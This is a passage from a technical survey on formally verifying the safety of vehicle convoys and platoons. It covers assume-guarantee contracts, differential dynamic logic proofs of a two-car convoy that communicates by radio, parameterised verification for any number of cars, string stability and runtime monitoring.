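But a failed condition does not prove that the cars are unsafe. Suppose the signed errors obey

e₁' = −e₁ + 0.8e₂ and e₂' = −e₂ − 1.5e₁

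The gains are the same, but both errors die out because the second car's reaction counteracts the first car's error. V₁ and V₂ measure only the sizes of the errors, so they don't capture this effect.

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) expresses this kind of argument in the same form as a logical contract. In the logical version, a component must stay in its safe states while its assumption holds, and its guarantee must be true in all of those states. A separate check covers how the parts are connected: the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption on the whole system, must imply each part's assumption, and the parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee of the whole. In the numerical version, functions such as V₁ replace true-or-false conditions, and "is at least as large as" replaces "implies".

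Connecting components uses up some of the rate at which their errors would otherwise decay. Capucci and Myers call this amount slack. The slack from successive connections adds up, and the combined system is stable if some decay remains. For the two cars with a₁ = a₂ = 1, adding the inequalities gives

(V₁ + V₂)' ≤ −(1 − b₂)V₁ − (1 − b₁)V₂

This connection uses a slack equal to the larger of b₁ and b₂, which must be below 1. With b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 0.8, a fifth of the original decay rate remains. With b₁ = 0.2 and b₂ = 1.5, the sum V₁ + V₂ does not work, even though the product of the gains is only 0.3. V₁ + 0.4V₂ does work, because its rate of change is at most −0.4V₁ − 0.2V₂. An engineer may therefore have to rescale the components' functions before adding them.

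Under a second rule, a system has a certificate if a simpler system that simulates it has one. The paper's worked Lyapunov example connects two systems in series. The work is purely theoretical, and Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation to future work.

### Finding the assumptions

The main objection to contracts is that someone has to find them, which Bogomolov and colleagues call the hardest part of assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer can always choose H₂ itself as the assumption A, but then proving the first premise means solving the original problem. Contracts save work only if a simpler assumption is true of H₂ and strong enough to prove P. In the earlier example of a car joining a platoon, the missing assumption was that the lane change starts within 4 seconds of the leader's permission.

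Bogomolov and colleagues generate assumptions automatically by merging modes. In their small example, a controller chooses a speed of 1, 2 or 3 every 10 seconds, which gives 3¹⁰⁰ possible sequences in 1,000 seconds. The merged controller has a single mode with a speed between 1 and 3. An object that starts at position 0 then travels at most 3,000 in that time, so it cannot reach 4,000, and the proof does not have to consider each sequence separately.

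The merged controller is an over-approximation, so the second premise holds automatically. If the first premise fails, the algorithm applies counterexample-guided refinement to the controller alone, splitting merged modes when a counterexample is spurious. In the worst case, this restores the original controller. Checking a counterexample still involves both original components, but only along paths that match it.

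Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, search for a separate inductive invariant for each component. Only that component's own steps have to preserve its invariant, so the invariant can be simpler than one for the whole system. If every component meets its contract, the local invariants together form an inductive invariant for the whole system.

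The introductory example is a database protocol in which a manager asks several participants to commit a transaction. The safety requirement is that no participant commits if another aborts. The manager issues a commit only after every participant has reported that it is prepared, and never issues both a commit and an abort. A participant can abort on its own only before it has reported. Each of these three rules concerns a single component, and together they ensure that the protocol meets the requirement.

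Dardik and Kang also applied the method to an industrial protocol used at MongoDB, a database company. No existing automatic method could find an inductive invariant for this protocol, but theirs found one with some human help. This is good evidence that dividing the search can make a difficult proof possible, though it comes from only two case studies. Both protocols are purely discrete, so the method might help with the messages for joining and leaving a platoon, but an engineer would need another way to find the bounds on speeds and gaps.

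## Proving a communicating convoy safe in a program logic

Müller and colleagues' contracts limit how much a value can change from one reading to the next. Brieger and colleagues extended differential dynamic logic, which KeYmaera X uses, so that contracts can refer to every message sent so far. They used the extended logic to prove that a car never hits the car ahead, even if the radio loses any number of speed messages.

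### Hybrid programs and loop invariants

Differential dynamic logic describes a system as a hybrid program, built from these parts:

- x := e gives x the value of e, and x := * gives it an arbitrary value;
- ?Q lets the run continue only if Q is true;
- {x′ = e & Q} follows the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true;
- α; β runs α and then β;
- α ∪ β runs either α or β;
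- α* repeats α any number of times, including zero.

A test ?Q works like a guard, and the condition Q on a differential equation works like a mode invariant. Assigning an arbitrary value and then testing it limits the value to a range, so v := *; ?0 ≤ v ≤ 30 sets v to any speed from 0 to 30.

As in the refinement proofs, [α]p means that p holds after every run of α. Continuous motion may stop at any moment and a loop after any repetition, so when α is a loop of control and driving, [α]p means that p holds throughout every journey. Proving a safety property of a loop requires a loop invariant, an inductive invariant that each repetition preserves.

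*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Mitsch, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition between theorem provers, includes a small example about a car. In each cycle, the car either accelerates at 5, if its speed v is at most 5, or brakes at b. The differential equation includes the condition v ≥ 0, so the car cannot drive backwards. The claim is that v is never negative, and v ≥ 0 itself serves as the invariant.

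To prove that one repetition preserves the invariant, KeYmaera X solves the differential equation, which gives a speed of v + at after t seconds at acceleration a. It then has to prove that if v + as ≥ 0 for every s from 0 to t, then v + at ≥ 0. This is true because t is one of those times, and an algorithm can decide any statement of this kind about real numbers. The proof would work for any controller, because the model itself rules out driving backwards.

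Many differential equations have no convenient solution, but a proof can often use rates of change instead. Mitsch and colleagues describe a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity w, which obey

θ′ = w and w′ = −(g/L) sin θ − kw

Something may push the pendulum from time to time, and the claim is that it never swings up to the horizontal. The proof uses a quantity that behaves like energy:

E = (g/L)(1 − cos θ) + w²/2

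While the pendulum swings, E changes at the rate −kw², so it never increases. The model allows a push only if E stays below g/L afterwards. E would be at least g/L if the pendulum were horizontal, so the pendulum never reaches that position. This proof covers every positive value of gravity g, rod length L and friction k, and any number of pushes.

### Adding messages

Brieger and colleagues add three constructs. The program ch!e sends the value e on channel ch, ch?x receives a value and stores it in x, and α ∥ β runs two programs in parallel for the same length of time. The two programs cannot change each other's variables, so they influence each other only through messages. Sending and receiving happen at the same instant.

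An engineer can build less reliable channels from these parts. The program vel!u ∪ skip either sends the speed u or does nothing, which models a message that may be lost. Either outcome is possible each time the program runs, so a proof covers every pattern of losses, including any number in a row. To model a delay, the engineer adds a buffer program that receives a message, waits and passes it on.

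The logic records all messages and their timing. A formula can refer to the last position sent on a channel, or to the time since it was sent. Two programs that share a channel have the same record of it, so both of their specifications can use that record.

A contract has the form [α]{A, C} p, where A is an assumption about incoming messages and C is a commitment about outgoing ones. It makes two claims about every run of α:

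- C holds after each message if A held at every earlier point in the message history;
- if the run finishes and A held throughout, p holds at the end.

The word "earlier" prevents circular reasoning between two programs that rely on each other. A and C can refer to the messages but not to the variables that α changes, because the other program cannot access them.

### The two-car convoy

The convoy consists of a leader at position y and a follower at position x on a straight road. V is the maximum speed, T is the longest time between two position updates, and d is the gap at the last update. The cars can do the following:

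| Car | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | It changes speed | It picks any speed from 0 to V and sends a message, which may be lost |
| Follower | A speed message arrives | It adopts the new speed if d > TV and ignores the message otherwise |
| Follower | A position update arrives | It computes the new gap d and, if d ≤ TV, picks a speed below d/T |

Between these events, both cars drive at constant speed. Position updates are never lost. In the 2023 model, the leader has to send them on time. In *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), the follower instead has to measure the leader's position at least every T seconds, although the measurement is still formally a message from the leader.

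The safety claim is [follower ∥ leader] x < y. It assumes that the cars start more than d apart and that the follower's speed is between 0 and V and at most d/T. The 2024 version also assumes that the leader is not driving backwards at the start and that the clock that times the updates starts at zero. Without these last two assumptions, the claim is false. The leader could start at −30 metres per second, report its position and reverse into the follower, or the clock could start at −5, so that the first update could come five seconds late.

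The follower refuses some speed messages because accepting them could cause a crash. Let V be 30 metres per second and T be 0.1 seconds, so that TV is 3 metres. If the last update showed a gap of 2 metres, the follower has picked a speed below 20 metres per second, so it covers less than 2 metres before the next update.

Now the follower receives a message that the leader is driving at 30 metres per second. The message is true, and at that moment the follower could safely match that speed. But suppose it does so, the leader stops immediately afterwards, and the message about stopping is lost. The follower covers the 2 metres in 0.067 seconds, and the next position update may not come for 0.1 seconds.

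If the gap is more than 3 metres, the follower cannot reach the leader within 0.1 seconds even at full speed, so it can accept any speed up to V. Safety depends only on the position updates. The speed messages help the follower keep up, and the proof has to show that they do not compromise safety.

### One proof for each car

The claim x < y involves variables of both cars, so Brieger and colleagues split it into two claims about m, the leader's last reported position, which both cars' specifications can use. The follower's proof shows that x < m, and the leader's shows that m ≤ y.

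The leader's proof is short and needs no assumption about the follower. The leader's speed is always between 0 and V, so it never moves back from a position it has reported. It also commits to sending only speeds between 0 and V.

The follower assumes that every speed it receives is between 0 and V. Let v be its speed and s the time since the last update, which is at most T. The proof needs a loop invariant, and the following conditions work:

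- 0 ≤ v ≤ V and v ≤ d/T;
- x + (T − s)d/T ≤ m, so that halfway to the next deadline, for example, at least half of d is left;
- x + (T − s)v < m, so that at its present speed the follower will still be behind m when the next update is due.

These conditions hold at the start if we treat the leader's starting position as its first report. Every event then preserves them:

1. **The follower ignores a speed message.** Nothing changes.
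2. **It accepts a speed message.** This happens only if d > TV, so the new speed is at most V and therefore below d/T. By the second condition, the follower will still be behind m at the deadline. If the deadline has already come, the third condition says that x < m whatever the speed is.
3. **An update shows a gap above TV.** The follower keeps its speed, which is at most V, so it covers at most TV before the next deadline. That is less than the new gap.
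4. **An update shows a gap of at most TV.** The follower picks a speed below d/T, so it covers less than d in T seconds.
5. **The cars drive for t seconds.** The follower moves forward by vt, and the time to the deadline falls by t, so x + (T − s)v does not change. The second condition survives because v is at most d/T.

Since (T − s)v is never negative, the third condition gives x < m.

Brieger and colleagues give a different invariant, with x + (T − s)d/T < m in place of the last two conditions. This version fails immediately after a position update, when s = 0 and d = m − x, because the left side then equals m. The derivations in both papers work through the case of a speed message, where this slip does not matter. The convoy is still safe, as the corrected invariant shows.

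The last step is to combine the two proofs using an axiom of the logic. If α satisfies a contract on its own, then α ∥ β satisfies it too, as long as β does not interfere with the contract. Noninterference means that β changes no variables in the contract and uses the contract's channels only if α uses them too. The axiom is sound because β cannot give α any new behaviour and can only rule out runs of α whose messages or timing β cannot match.

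Both cars' contracts therefore hold for the whole convoy. The follower's assumption about speeds is the leader's commitment, so the convoy needs no outside assumption. Together, the two results imply x < m ≤ y. Each car's contract is proved without examining the other car's program or listing the orders in which the two cars' events can happen.

### What the model leaves out

Both cars in the model change speed instantly, but the proof doesn't require this of the leader. The follower's proof relies only on the leader never reversing and never sending a speed outside the range from 0 to V, so it also holds for a leader that brakes gradually.

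The simplification is serious for the follower. Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres. The leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and every speed message is lost. The follower's rule lets it keep driving at 30 metres per second until an update shows a gap of 3 metres or less. The gap reaches 3 metres after about 2.4 seconds, when the follower is 14 metres per second faster than the leader. The follower in the model can drop to any lower speed at once, but a real car that can brake only as hard as the leader would hit the leader about a fifth of a second later.

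A realistic follower would have to account for braking distances long before the gap shrinks to TV. The follower would then need a new control rule and a new proof, but the leader's proof could stay as it is.

Transmission delays are less dangerous here than measurement errors. The leader does not reverse, so an old report never places it ahead of its real position, and the follower is more cautious as a result. The proof would still work if reports arrived late, as long as they arrived in order and no more than T seconds apart. But if the sensor places the leader half a metre too far ahead, the follower can end up half a metre past the leader's real position.

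The model also treats the cars as points, so an engineer has to subtract the leader's length from the gap.

### What relative completeness means

A proof calculus is complete if it can prove every true formula of its logic. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no calculus that a computer could apply is complete for differential dynamic logic or its extension with messages. Logicians therefore ask whether a calculus is complete relative to some simpler language, meaning that it could prove every true formula if all the true statements of that language were taken as axioms.

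The main result of the 2024 article is a relative completeness proof in two stages. Brieger and colleagues first show that their calculus is complete relative to a language about differential equations and message histories. They then add axioms for encoding an entire message history as a single real number, which make the calculus complete relative to a language about differential equations alone.

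Differential dynamic logic without messages was already known to be complete relative to that same language, so communication adds no new kind of unprovable truth. If an engineer cannot prove a true claim about a convoy, the difficulty lies in the differential equations or in finding the right invariant, not in a missing rule for messages or parallel programs.

The theorem does not provide a method for finding proofs, because no program can supply all the true statements about differential equations. It also does not guarantee that proofs will be short. In the worst case, each order of the two programs' messages leads to a different state, so the completeness argument uses specifications that describe every way the messages can interleave. The convoy needs only a few inequalities because its safety depends on the last reported position and not on the order of earlier messages.

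### Hybrid CSP and HHLPar

Hybrid CSP is an older language that also combines differential equations with parallel processes and messages. It has a construct that lets continuous motion run until a message interrupts it, which suits a car that keeps driving until it receives an order.

In hybrid CSP, continuous motion must continue until its condition fails or a message interrupts it, whereas in Brieger and colleagues' language it may stop at any time. Brieger and colleagues object that the hybrid CSP rule can easily leave parallel processes with no possible duration in common. For example, if one process must run for exactly one second and a parallel one for exactly two, they can never finish together. Any claim about the end of a run then holds only because no run ends, as with the two cars that each had to drive faster than the other.

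Their criticism that some methods only postpone dealing with the many possible orders of events also covers existing logics for hybrid CSP. In these logics, the rules for parallel processes list those orders in the conclusion.

*HHLPar* (Jin, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) presents an automated prover for parallel hybrid CSP. The prover first works out a description of each process's possible events: how long it may wait for a message, how its variables change in the meantime, and what values it sends. It then matches these descriptions event by event to obtain one for the whole system, so Brieger and colleagues' objection probably applies to HHLPar too, at least when processes do many things independently. Jin and colleagues tested the prover on a simplified cruise control system, but that test does not show how it would perform on a long platoon.

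HHLPar's logic has been proved sound in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. The tool is a Python program that relies on the commercial Wolfram Engine for differential equations and arithmetic. The soundness proof does not rule out bugs in the Python code or in Wolfram Engine. KeYmaera X limits this risk with a small trusted core that checks every proof step, but it also relies on an external solver for arithmetic.

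The provers differ in whether they handle communication:

| Prover | Messages between parallel processes | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| KeYmaera X | Not in its language, though contracts can model them | Nothing, invariants or a full script, depending on the problem |
| HHL Prover | Yes | An interactive proof in Isabelle/HOL |
| HHLPy | No | Invariants and the rules for proving them |
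| HHLPar | Yes | Less than HHL Prover, because it automates much of the proof |

In 2023, Brieger and colleagues presented the convoy proof on paper and left for future work a version of their calculus suited to theorem provers. A theorem prover would have rejected the printed invariant at the first position update.

### How much provers do by themselves

Mitsch and colleagues tested KeYmaera X in three ways. In automatic mode, it received only the model and the claim. With hints, it also received facts such as loop invariants. With scripts, it used commands that a person had written for the particular problem. The table shows how many problems it solved in 2025.

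| Category | Problems | Automatic | With hints | With scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hybrid models | 61 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Nonlinear continuous motion | 141 | 59 | 96 | 107 |
| Games against an opponent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Case studies | 8 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The case studies are the closest to real applications. Three are about train control, three are about avoiding collisions between aircraft, and two are about collision avoidance for robots. With scripts, KeYmaera X solved all eight in 7.5 seconds on average and 31 seconds at most, not counting the work of writing the scripts. Mitsch and colleagues say that recent improvements in automation have helped mainly with purely continuous problems and have not yet reached their potential on the case studies.

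In the nonlinear category, hints raised the number of problems KeYmaera X solved from 59 to 96 out of 141, which suggests that finding invariants is a major obstacle. HHLPy, whose users supply the invariants, solved 103 of the same problems. For most of the other 38, its developers had not found a suitable invariant. Some unsolved problems may only have needed more time, since KeYmaera X stopped after 60 seconds in this category and HHLPy after 300.

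HHLPy also verified a cruise control system drawn as a block diagram in Simulink, a widely used engineering tool. A program translated the diagram into hybrid CSP, and people then added the claim to be proved and the invariants. HHLPy reduced the proof to seven logical conditions, and an automatic solver proved them all.

These results provide little evidence about how well the tools handle communication. Most of the problems were originally written in differential dynamic logic, which has no messages, and HHLPar was not entered. HHL Prover, which supports messages, was entered only in the small-model category, where it proved 49 of the 61 problems.

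A language model could also propose invariants or write proof scripts. The prover checks each step, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but does not lead to a false theorem. A language model that can do this for ordinary software might not be able to do it for vehicles, because the follower's invariant has to hold while the vehicle drives between discrete steps, as well as across the steps themselves, which are all that a software invariant has to cover.

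The prover cannot check whether the vehicle model is realistic, so if a language model writes both the vehicle model and the proof, an engineer still has to compare the vehicle model with the real cars.

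## Proofs that hold for any number of vehicles

Brieger and colleagues proved that a two-car convoy is safe, and Li and colleagues verified a system of seven cars with Verse. Most of the other results so far also hold only for a fixed number of vehicles. A road operator doesn't know in advance how many vehicles will join a platoon, so would like one proof that covers any number.

Checking platoons of 3, 4 and 5 vehicles gives no guarantee about a platoon of 50. Suppose cars drive 6 metres apart and, whenever the leader slows down, each gap shrinks by 15% more than the gap ahead of it. If the first gap shrinks by 0.5 metres, the fifth shrinks by 0.87 metres and the eighteenth by 5.4. The nineteenth would have to shrink by 6.2 metres, so those cars collide. Software can also have faults that appear only in larger platoons. A leader that stores its followers' numbers in three bits can tell eight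 followers apart, but it has to give the ninth a number that another car already has.

Parameterised verification checks whether a system is safe for every possible number of components. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) points out that this is difficult because there are infinitely many networks to analyse. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a system is safe for every number of vehicles, even if each vehicle has finitely many states and a program could completely check any platoon of a fixed size.

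The reason is that a platoon can simulate a computer. Each vehicle's mode stores one square of the computer's memory tape, and one vehicle also holds a marker that shows where the program is working. The vehicles pass the marker to their neighbours by message. The bad state is the mode "program finished". A platoon of n vehicles can carry out any computation that needs at most n squares, and if the program needs more, the platoon gets stuck without reaching the bad state. A program that finishes uses only finitely many squares, so some platoon is long enough to reach the bad state. All platoons are therefore safe exactly when the program never finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

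This construction uses no clocks or real numbers, so simplifying the vehicles' motion does not help. Researchers instead restrict how the vehicles interact or which properties they check, or they ask a person to supply an invariant.

### Small-model theorems

A small-model theorem provides a number N such that if a system of any size violates a requirement, some system with at most N components violates it too. Checking every size up to N therefore shows whether the requirement holds for all sizes. In *A Small Model Theorem for Rectangular Hybrid Automata Networks* (2012), Johnson and Mitra proved such a theorem for networks of rectangular automata, whose rates of change have constant bounds. Each automaton has pointers to a few others and can read their states. A car, for example, might have a pointer to the car in front.

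They applied the theorem to inductive invariants, as in the cruise-controller queue. The proposed invariant is that every car is at least 1 behind the car in front. If a step in a queue of 50 cars breaks it, some car ends up less than 1 behind the car in front. If we keep only these two cars, the invariant still holds before the step, because removing cars cannot falsify a statement about all pairs. The two cars can still move as they did, provided that the first car in a queue may move in any way a follower can. The same failure therefore occurs with two cars, so checking the invariant for two cars is enough to verify it for a queue of any length.

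Other requirements involve more cars. For a lane change, the argument must keep the car that changes lanes, its neighbours in both lanes and every car mentioned in the requirement. The argument fails for a condition such as "behind every car there is another", because each car kept would require keeping another.

The engineer also has to propose the invariant, since the theorem only helps check it. If the proposed condition fails the check, the system may still be safe, and the engineer has to look for a stronger condition. Johnson and Mitra used the method to verify some proposed invariants and find counterexamples to others, for instance in Fischer's protocol, where processes rely on timing to take turns with a shared resource.

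In their networks, each jump changes only one automaton, so the cars' sensors cannot all update at once. *Decidability of Verification of Safety Properties of Spatial Families* (Damm, Horbach and Sofronie-Stokkermans, 2016) removes this restriction and applies its version to a two-lane highway. Each car has four pointers, to the nearest cars ahead and behind in its own lane and in the other lane. The pointers can go out of date between sensor updates. A car either approaches the car ahead or falls back, and its speed can take any value within constant bounds.

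The theorem bounds the size of the systems to check by a polynomial in the length of the safety property. It requires an entry condition, such as "all pointers are correct and all cars are far enough apart", that holds again after every sensor update and after jumps such as lane changes. Any journey then splits into short pieces that each begin in a state satisfying this condition, so checking one piece is enough.

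They tested whether any two cars in the same lane keep a minimum distance. A car could change lanes only if the neighbours its pointers identified were far enough away, so the researchers expected this property to hold. Their tool found a counterexample in which the car's pointers were out of date and another car was now between the two neighbours they pointed to in the other lane. When the researchers required a sensor update immediately before every lane change, the tool proved the property in about 5 seconds.

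The largest formula in that proof contained 215 names for cars, some of which may refer to the same car. A "small" model can therefore contain more cars than any real platoon. The check was still fast because the tool reduced it to a single logical formula instead of building a product automaton. The vehicle model unrealistically lets a car drop from full speed to zero instantly, so the proof does not cover braking distances, which matter for safety.

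Newer work computes which designs are safe. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn, 2025) leaves quantities such as distances and rates as unknowns and derives the weakest condition on them that makes a property an inductive invariant. For a water tank whose alarm level is below its overflow level, their program took 0.8 seconds to derive that the inflow must not exceed the outflow once the water reaches the alarm level. The corresponding condition in the two-car model is e ≥ 1, which we found by hand. The paper extends the method to a chain of any number of tanks, each feeding the next, and mentions distances between cars on a highway as another use. Deriving such conditions can take exponential time.

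For purely discrete protocols, *Formal Verification of Parameterized Systems based on Induction* (2025) describes a program that helps find the extra invariants needed to make a safety property inductive. Its examples include protocols that keep the memories of several processors consistent.

### From two cars to a highway

A hybrid program in differential dynamic logic has a fixed list of variables, such as x for the follower's position and y for the leader's. Quantified differential dynamic logic replaces them with functions, so x(i), v(i) and a(i) are the position, speed and acceleration of car i. A single statement, such as "for all cars i, x(i)′ = v(i)", can then describe every car moving at once. Platzer compares this change to the step from propositional logic, which deals with fixed statements, to first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects.

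*Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) uses this logic to prove that cars on a highway never collide, however many there are. It builds up the proof in four steps.

**Two cars.** All cars can brake at b or more but never harder than B, and can accelerate at A at most. A car learns the position and speed of the car ahead at least every ε seconds. A follower f is safely behind a leader ℓ if it is behind it and

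x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_ℓ + v_ℓ²/(2B)

In other words, the follower would stop behind the leader even if its own brakes were the weakest allowed and the leader braked as hard as possible. The follower may brake at any time. It may choose another acceleration only if there is additional room of

(A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f)

which allows for ε seconds at full acceleration before it can react.

Let both cars drive at 30 metres per second, with b = 5.5, B = 6 and A = 2 metres per second squared and ε = 0.1 seconds. The safety condition alone requires a gap of 6.8 metres, which is already more than the San Diego cars had. The additional room is 4.1 metres, for a total of 10.9 metres. If all cars had the same brakes, with b = B = 6, 4.0 metres would be enough. Most of the distance is therefore needed because we don't know how well each car can brake. Unlike the follower in the convoy proof, the follower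 here never needs to change speed instantly.

**A lane.** Every car applies the same rule to the car directly ahead. The proof has to show that it is then safely behind *all* the cars ahead. Suppose car i is safely behind car j, and j is safely behind k. Since b is at most B,

x_i + v_i²/(2b) < x_j + v_j²/(2B) ≤ x_j + v_j²/(2b) < x_k + v_k²/(2B)

so i is also safely behind k. Reaction delays do not add up to a crash at the back of the lane, because each car has room to stop whatever the car ahead does. An engineer can also replace the cruise controller with any other that is proved safe for two cars, and the rest of the proof stays the same.

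A new car may appear in the lane only if it is safely behind the car in front and the car behind is safely behind it. A car may disappear at any time, because the car behind it was already safely behind the car ahead. The proof covers several cars entering and leaving at the same moment. Platzer's *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012) uses a similar condition for cars entering from on-ramps. Without this condition, the model would allow a car to appear just in front of a fast one.

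In the verified design for several lanes, a car that changes lanes first appears in the new lane, occupies both for a while, and then disappears from the old one. A car may merge only where there is already enough room. This avoids a conflict that arises in protocols where a merging car asks the car ahead to speed up and the car behind to slow down. If one car merges in front of you and another behind you, you receive both requests and cannot obey both.

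The proof assumes that at every update each car has the exact position and speed of the car directly ahead, and that all cars receive their updates at the same moments. Loos and colleagues leave sensor errors, unsynchronised updates and curved lanes to future work. A late message is less serious, because a car that has received nothing for ε seconds can start to brake. The rule always allows this, since the safety condition already assumes that the car ahead may brake as hard as it can.

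With a longer ε, an update is more likely to arrive in time, but the car must accelerate more gently. In the example above, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds increases the additional room from 4.1 to 20.8 metres. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) studies this trade-off by combining the proof with a model of wireless communication.

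Loos, Platzer and Nistor report proving the two-car step in the theorem prover KeYmaera. For the later steps they refer to written proofs, so a slip like the one in the printed convoy invariant is harder to rule out there.

### Aircraft that circle to avoid each other

A later paper, *Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers* (Loos, Renshaw and Platzer, 2013), gives computer-checked proofs for any number of aircraft. The modelled aircraft fly in two dimensions at constant speed v and steer by changing their turn rate, which is at most Ω. The smallest circle an aircraft can fly has radius r = v/Ω, which is 2 kilometres at 100 metres per second and 0.05 radians per second. Any two aircraft must stay at least a distance p apart.

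In the design called Big Disc, each aircraft is at the centre of a reserved disc of radius 2r that moves with it. When two discs come within a distance p of each other, both discs stop, and each aircraft flies a circle of radius r that passes through the centre of its own disc. The circle fits inside the disc because no point on it is more than 2r from the centre. Each aircraft must return to the centre before it flies on.

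Small Discs needs less space than Big Disc. Each aircraft has a disc of radius r to its left or right, and circles along the disc's edge if there is a conflict. The aircraft may move its disc to the other side if there is room. Aircraft must take turns to do this, because two that switch at the same time could end up with overlapping discs. In the example, the centres of two discs need to be 4 kilometres plus p apart, compared with 8 kilometres plus p for Big Disc.

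The safety proof requires that the discs stay at least p apart and that each aircraft stays inside its disc. Both conditions hold for any number of aircraft, even when a new one arrives while others are circling. The prover, KeYmaeraD, needed a hand-written script of 330 lines for Big Disc and 309 for Small Discs. The equations for curved flight have no polynomial solution, so the proof uses rates of change, as the pendulum proof does. Platzer's *Quantified Differential Invariants* had extended that technique to any number of vehicles.

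Unlike the highway model, the aircraft model has no reaction time ε, so the aircraft must begin to circle at the exact moment their discs come within p. If two aircraft each fly towards the other at 100 metres per second, they get 200 metres closer during every second of delay, so a real system would have to start circling correspondingly earlier. The theorem also covers only safety, so it still holds if the aircraft circle forever and never arrive.

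Johnson and Mitra verified a landing protocol for small airports. According to Loos, Renshaw and Platzer, the model divides the airspace into regions and uses a clock to represent flight through each one. The proof requires a limit on how many aircraft can be landing at once.

### Symmetry between identical vehicles

When vehicles are interchangeable, a tool can count how many are in each mode instead of tracking each one. For the eight six-mode cars considered earlier, this reduces the 1,679,616 combined modes to 1,287. In *Anonymized Reachability of Hybrid Automata Networks*, Johnson and Mitra (2014) use this kind of counting to compute reachable sets. They group automata into classes, describe each class by a formula, and record how many automata are in each class.

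This method works if swapping two vehicles makes no difference. In a platoon, a swap usually does make a difference, because swapping the third car with the seventh changes who follows whom. The method is therefore better suited to checking the requests that cars all send to one leader than to checking the gaps between cars in a line.

Motion can also be symmetric. An aircraft turns the same way wherever it is and whichever way it faces, so a tool can compute a reachable set once, then shift and rotate it for other aircraft or other parts of the route. *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* (Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues, 2019) reused sets this way for aircraft that fly between waypoints, and cut computation time by up to 66%. *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications* (2020) merges modes that are copies of one another, which leaves a smaller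 automaton to analyse. *SceneChecker* (2020) describes a tool based on this idea that was more than 30 times as fast as the 2019 tool and more accurate.

The 2019 tool shares sets between vehicles that do not interact, whereas a platoon car's motion depends on the car ahead. Symmetry reduces the computation needed to check each number of vehicles, but does not by itself produce a proof for every number. The reduction may let an engineer reach the bound of a small-model theorem that would otherwise be out of range.

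### String stability

In the example of the 19 gaps, the platoon was not string stable, because the disturbance grew from car to car. For linear control laws, engineers test this with a transfer function Γ(s), which relates a car's motion to that of the car ahead. If the speed of the car ahead rises and falls as a sine wave of angular frequency ω, the follower's speed does the same, with an amplitude |Γ(jω)| times as large, where j is the square root of −1. The platoon is string stable if

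|Γ(jω)| ≤ 1 for every ω

If all cars are identical, one calculation covers a platoon of any length.

Suppose a follower tries to keep a constant gap using only its own sensors. Its acceleration is k_p times the spacing error plus k_d times the difference in speed, which gives

Γ(s) = (k_d s + k_p)/(s² + k_d s + k_p)

With k_p = 1 and k_d = 2, |Γ(jω)|² equals (1 + 4ω²)/(1 + ω²)². Its largest value is 4/3, at ω = 0.71, which corresponds to a period of about 9 seconds. At this frequency, the amplitude grows by 15.5% from each car to the next. If the leader's speed varies by 1 metre per second, the formula gives a variation of more than 30 metres per second for the 24th follower. Changing the gains does not prevent this growth, because |Γ(jω)| is above 1 whenever ω² is below 2k_p.

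One remedy is to let the planned gap grow with speed. With these gains, adding the distance a vehicle travels in 0.45 seconds makes the platoon string stable, but at 30 metres per second this lengthens each gap by 13.5 metres.

Radio makes a constant gap possible. If the follower also adds the acceleration of the car ahead to its own, and the data arrive instantly, Γ equals 1 and disturbances do not grow. But with any delay, however short, |Γ(jω)| exceeds 1 for some waves. These are the results for the 9-second wave with the same gains:

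| Data the follower uses | Growth per car | Growth over 49 followers |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensors only | 15.5% | 1,150 times |
| Sensors and radio, 0.1 seconds late | 2.3% | 3.0 times |
| Sensors and radio, 0.02 seconds late | 0.4% | 1.2 times |

Waves that repeat more often can grow more. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, a wave that repeats every second grows by 17% per car. The San Diego cars also received data directly from the lead car, so they did not have to rely on a signal passed through every car in between.

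String stability limits how a disturbance changes along the platoon, but not how large it is at the start, so the cars can still collide. If the cars are 6.5 metres apart and hard braking shrinks the first gap by 7 metres, the first two cars collide, even if every later gap would have shrunk less. The test also assumes that each car can brake as hard as its control law requires, and that messages arrive. In Chen and Cetinkaya's simulations, the cars missed most messages and collided, even though they met a string stability condition.

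Freedom from collisions also does not imply string stability. The highway rule of Loos, Platzer and Nistor lets every car brake harder than the car ahead at any time. A slight slowdown at the front can therefore grow until cars further back stop completely on an open road, without any collision.

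## Checking that the running vehicle matches the verified model

The highway rule of Loos, Platzer and Nistor lets a car drive 10.9 metres behind another at 30 metres per second. It assumes that the follower can brake at 5.5 metres per second squared or more and that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6. With worn tyres, the follower may manage only 4, in which case the proof is still correct but does not cover this car. If the car ahead then brakes at 6, it stops in 75 metres while the follower needs 112.5, so they collide even if the follower reacts at once.

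A vehicle can depart from its model in other ways too:

- A sensor may report a gap that is half a metre too long, while the proof assumes exact readings.
- A busy computer may take 0.5 seconds over a decision that the model allows 0.1 seconds for. At 30 metres per second, the car then travels 15 metres between decisions instead of 3.
- The proof is about a hybrid program, but the car runs machine code. A programmer may have translated the rule wrongly, and the processor rounds its numbers.
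- Other road users may break the assumptions, for example by cutting in where the model allows no car to appear.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method that checks for such departures while the vehicle is running.

### From a proof to a monitor

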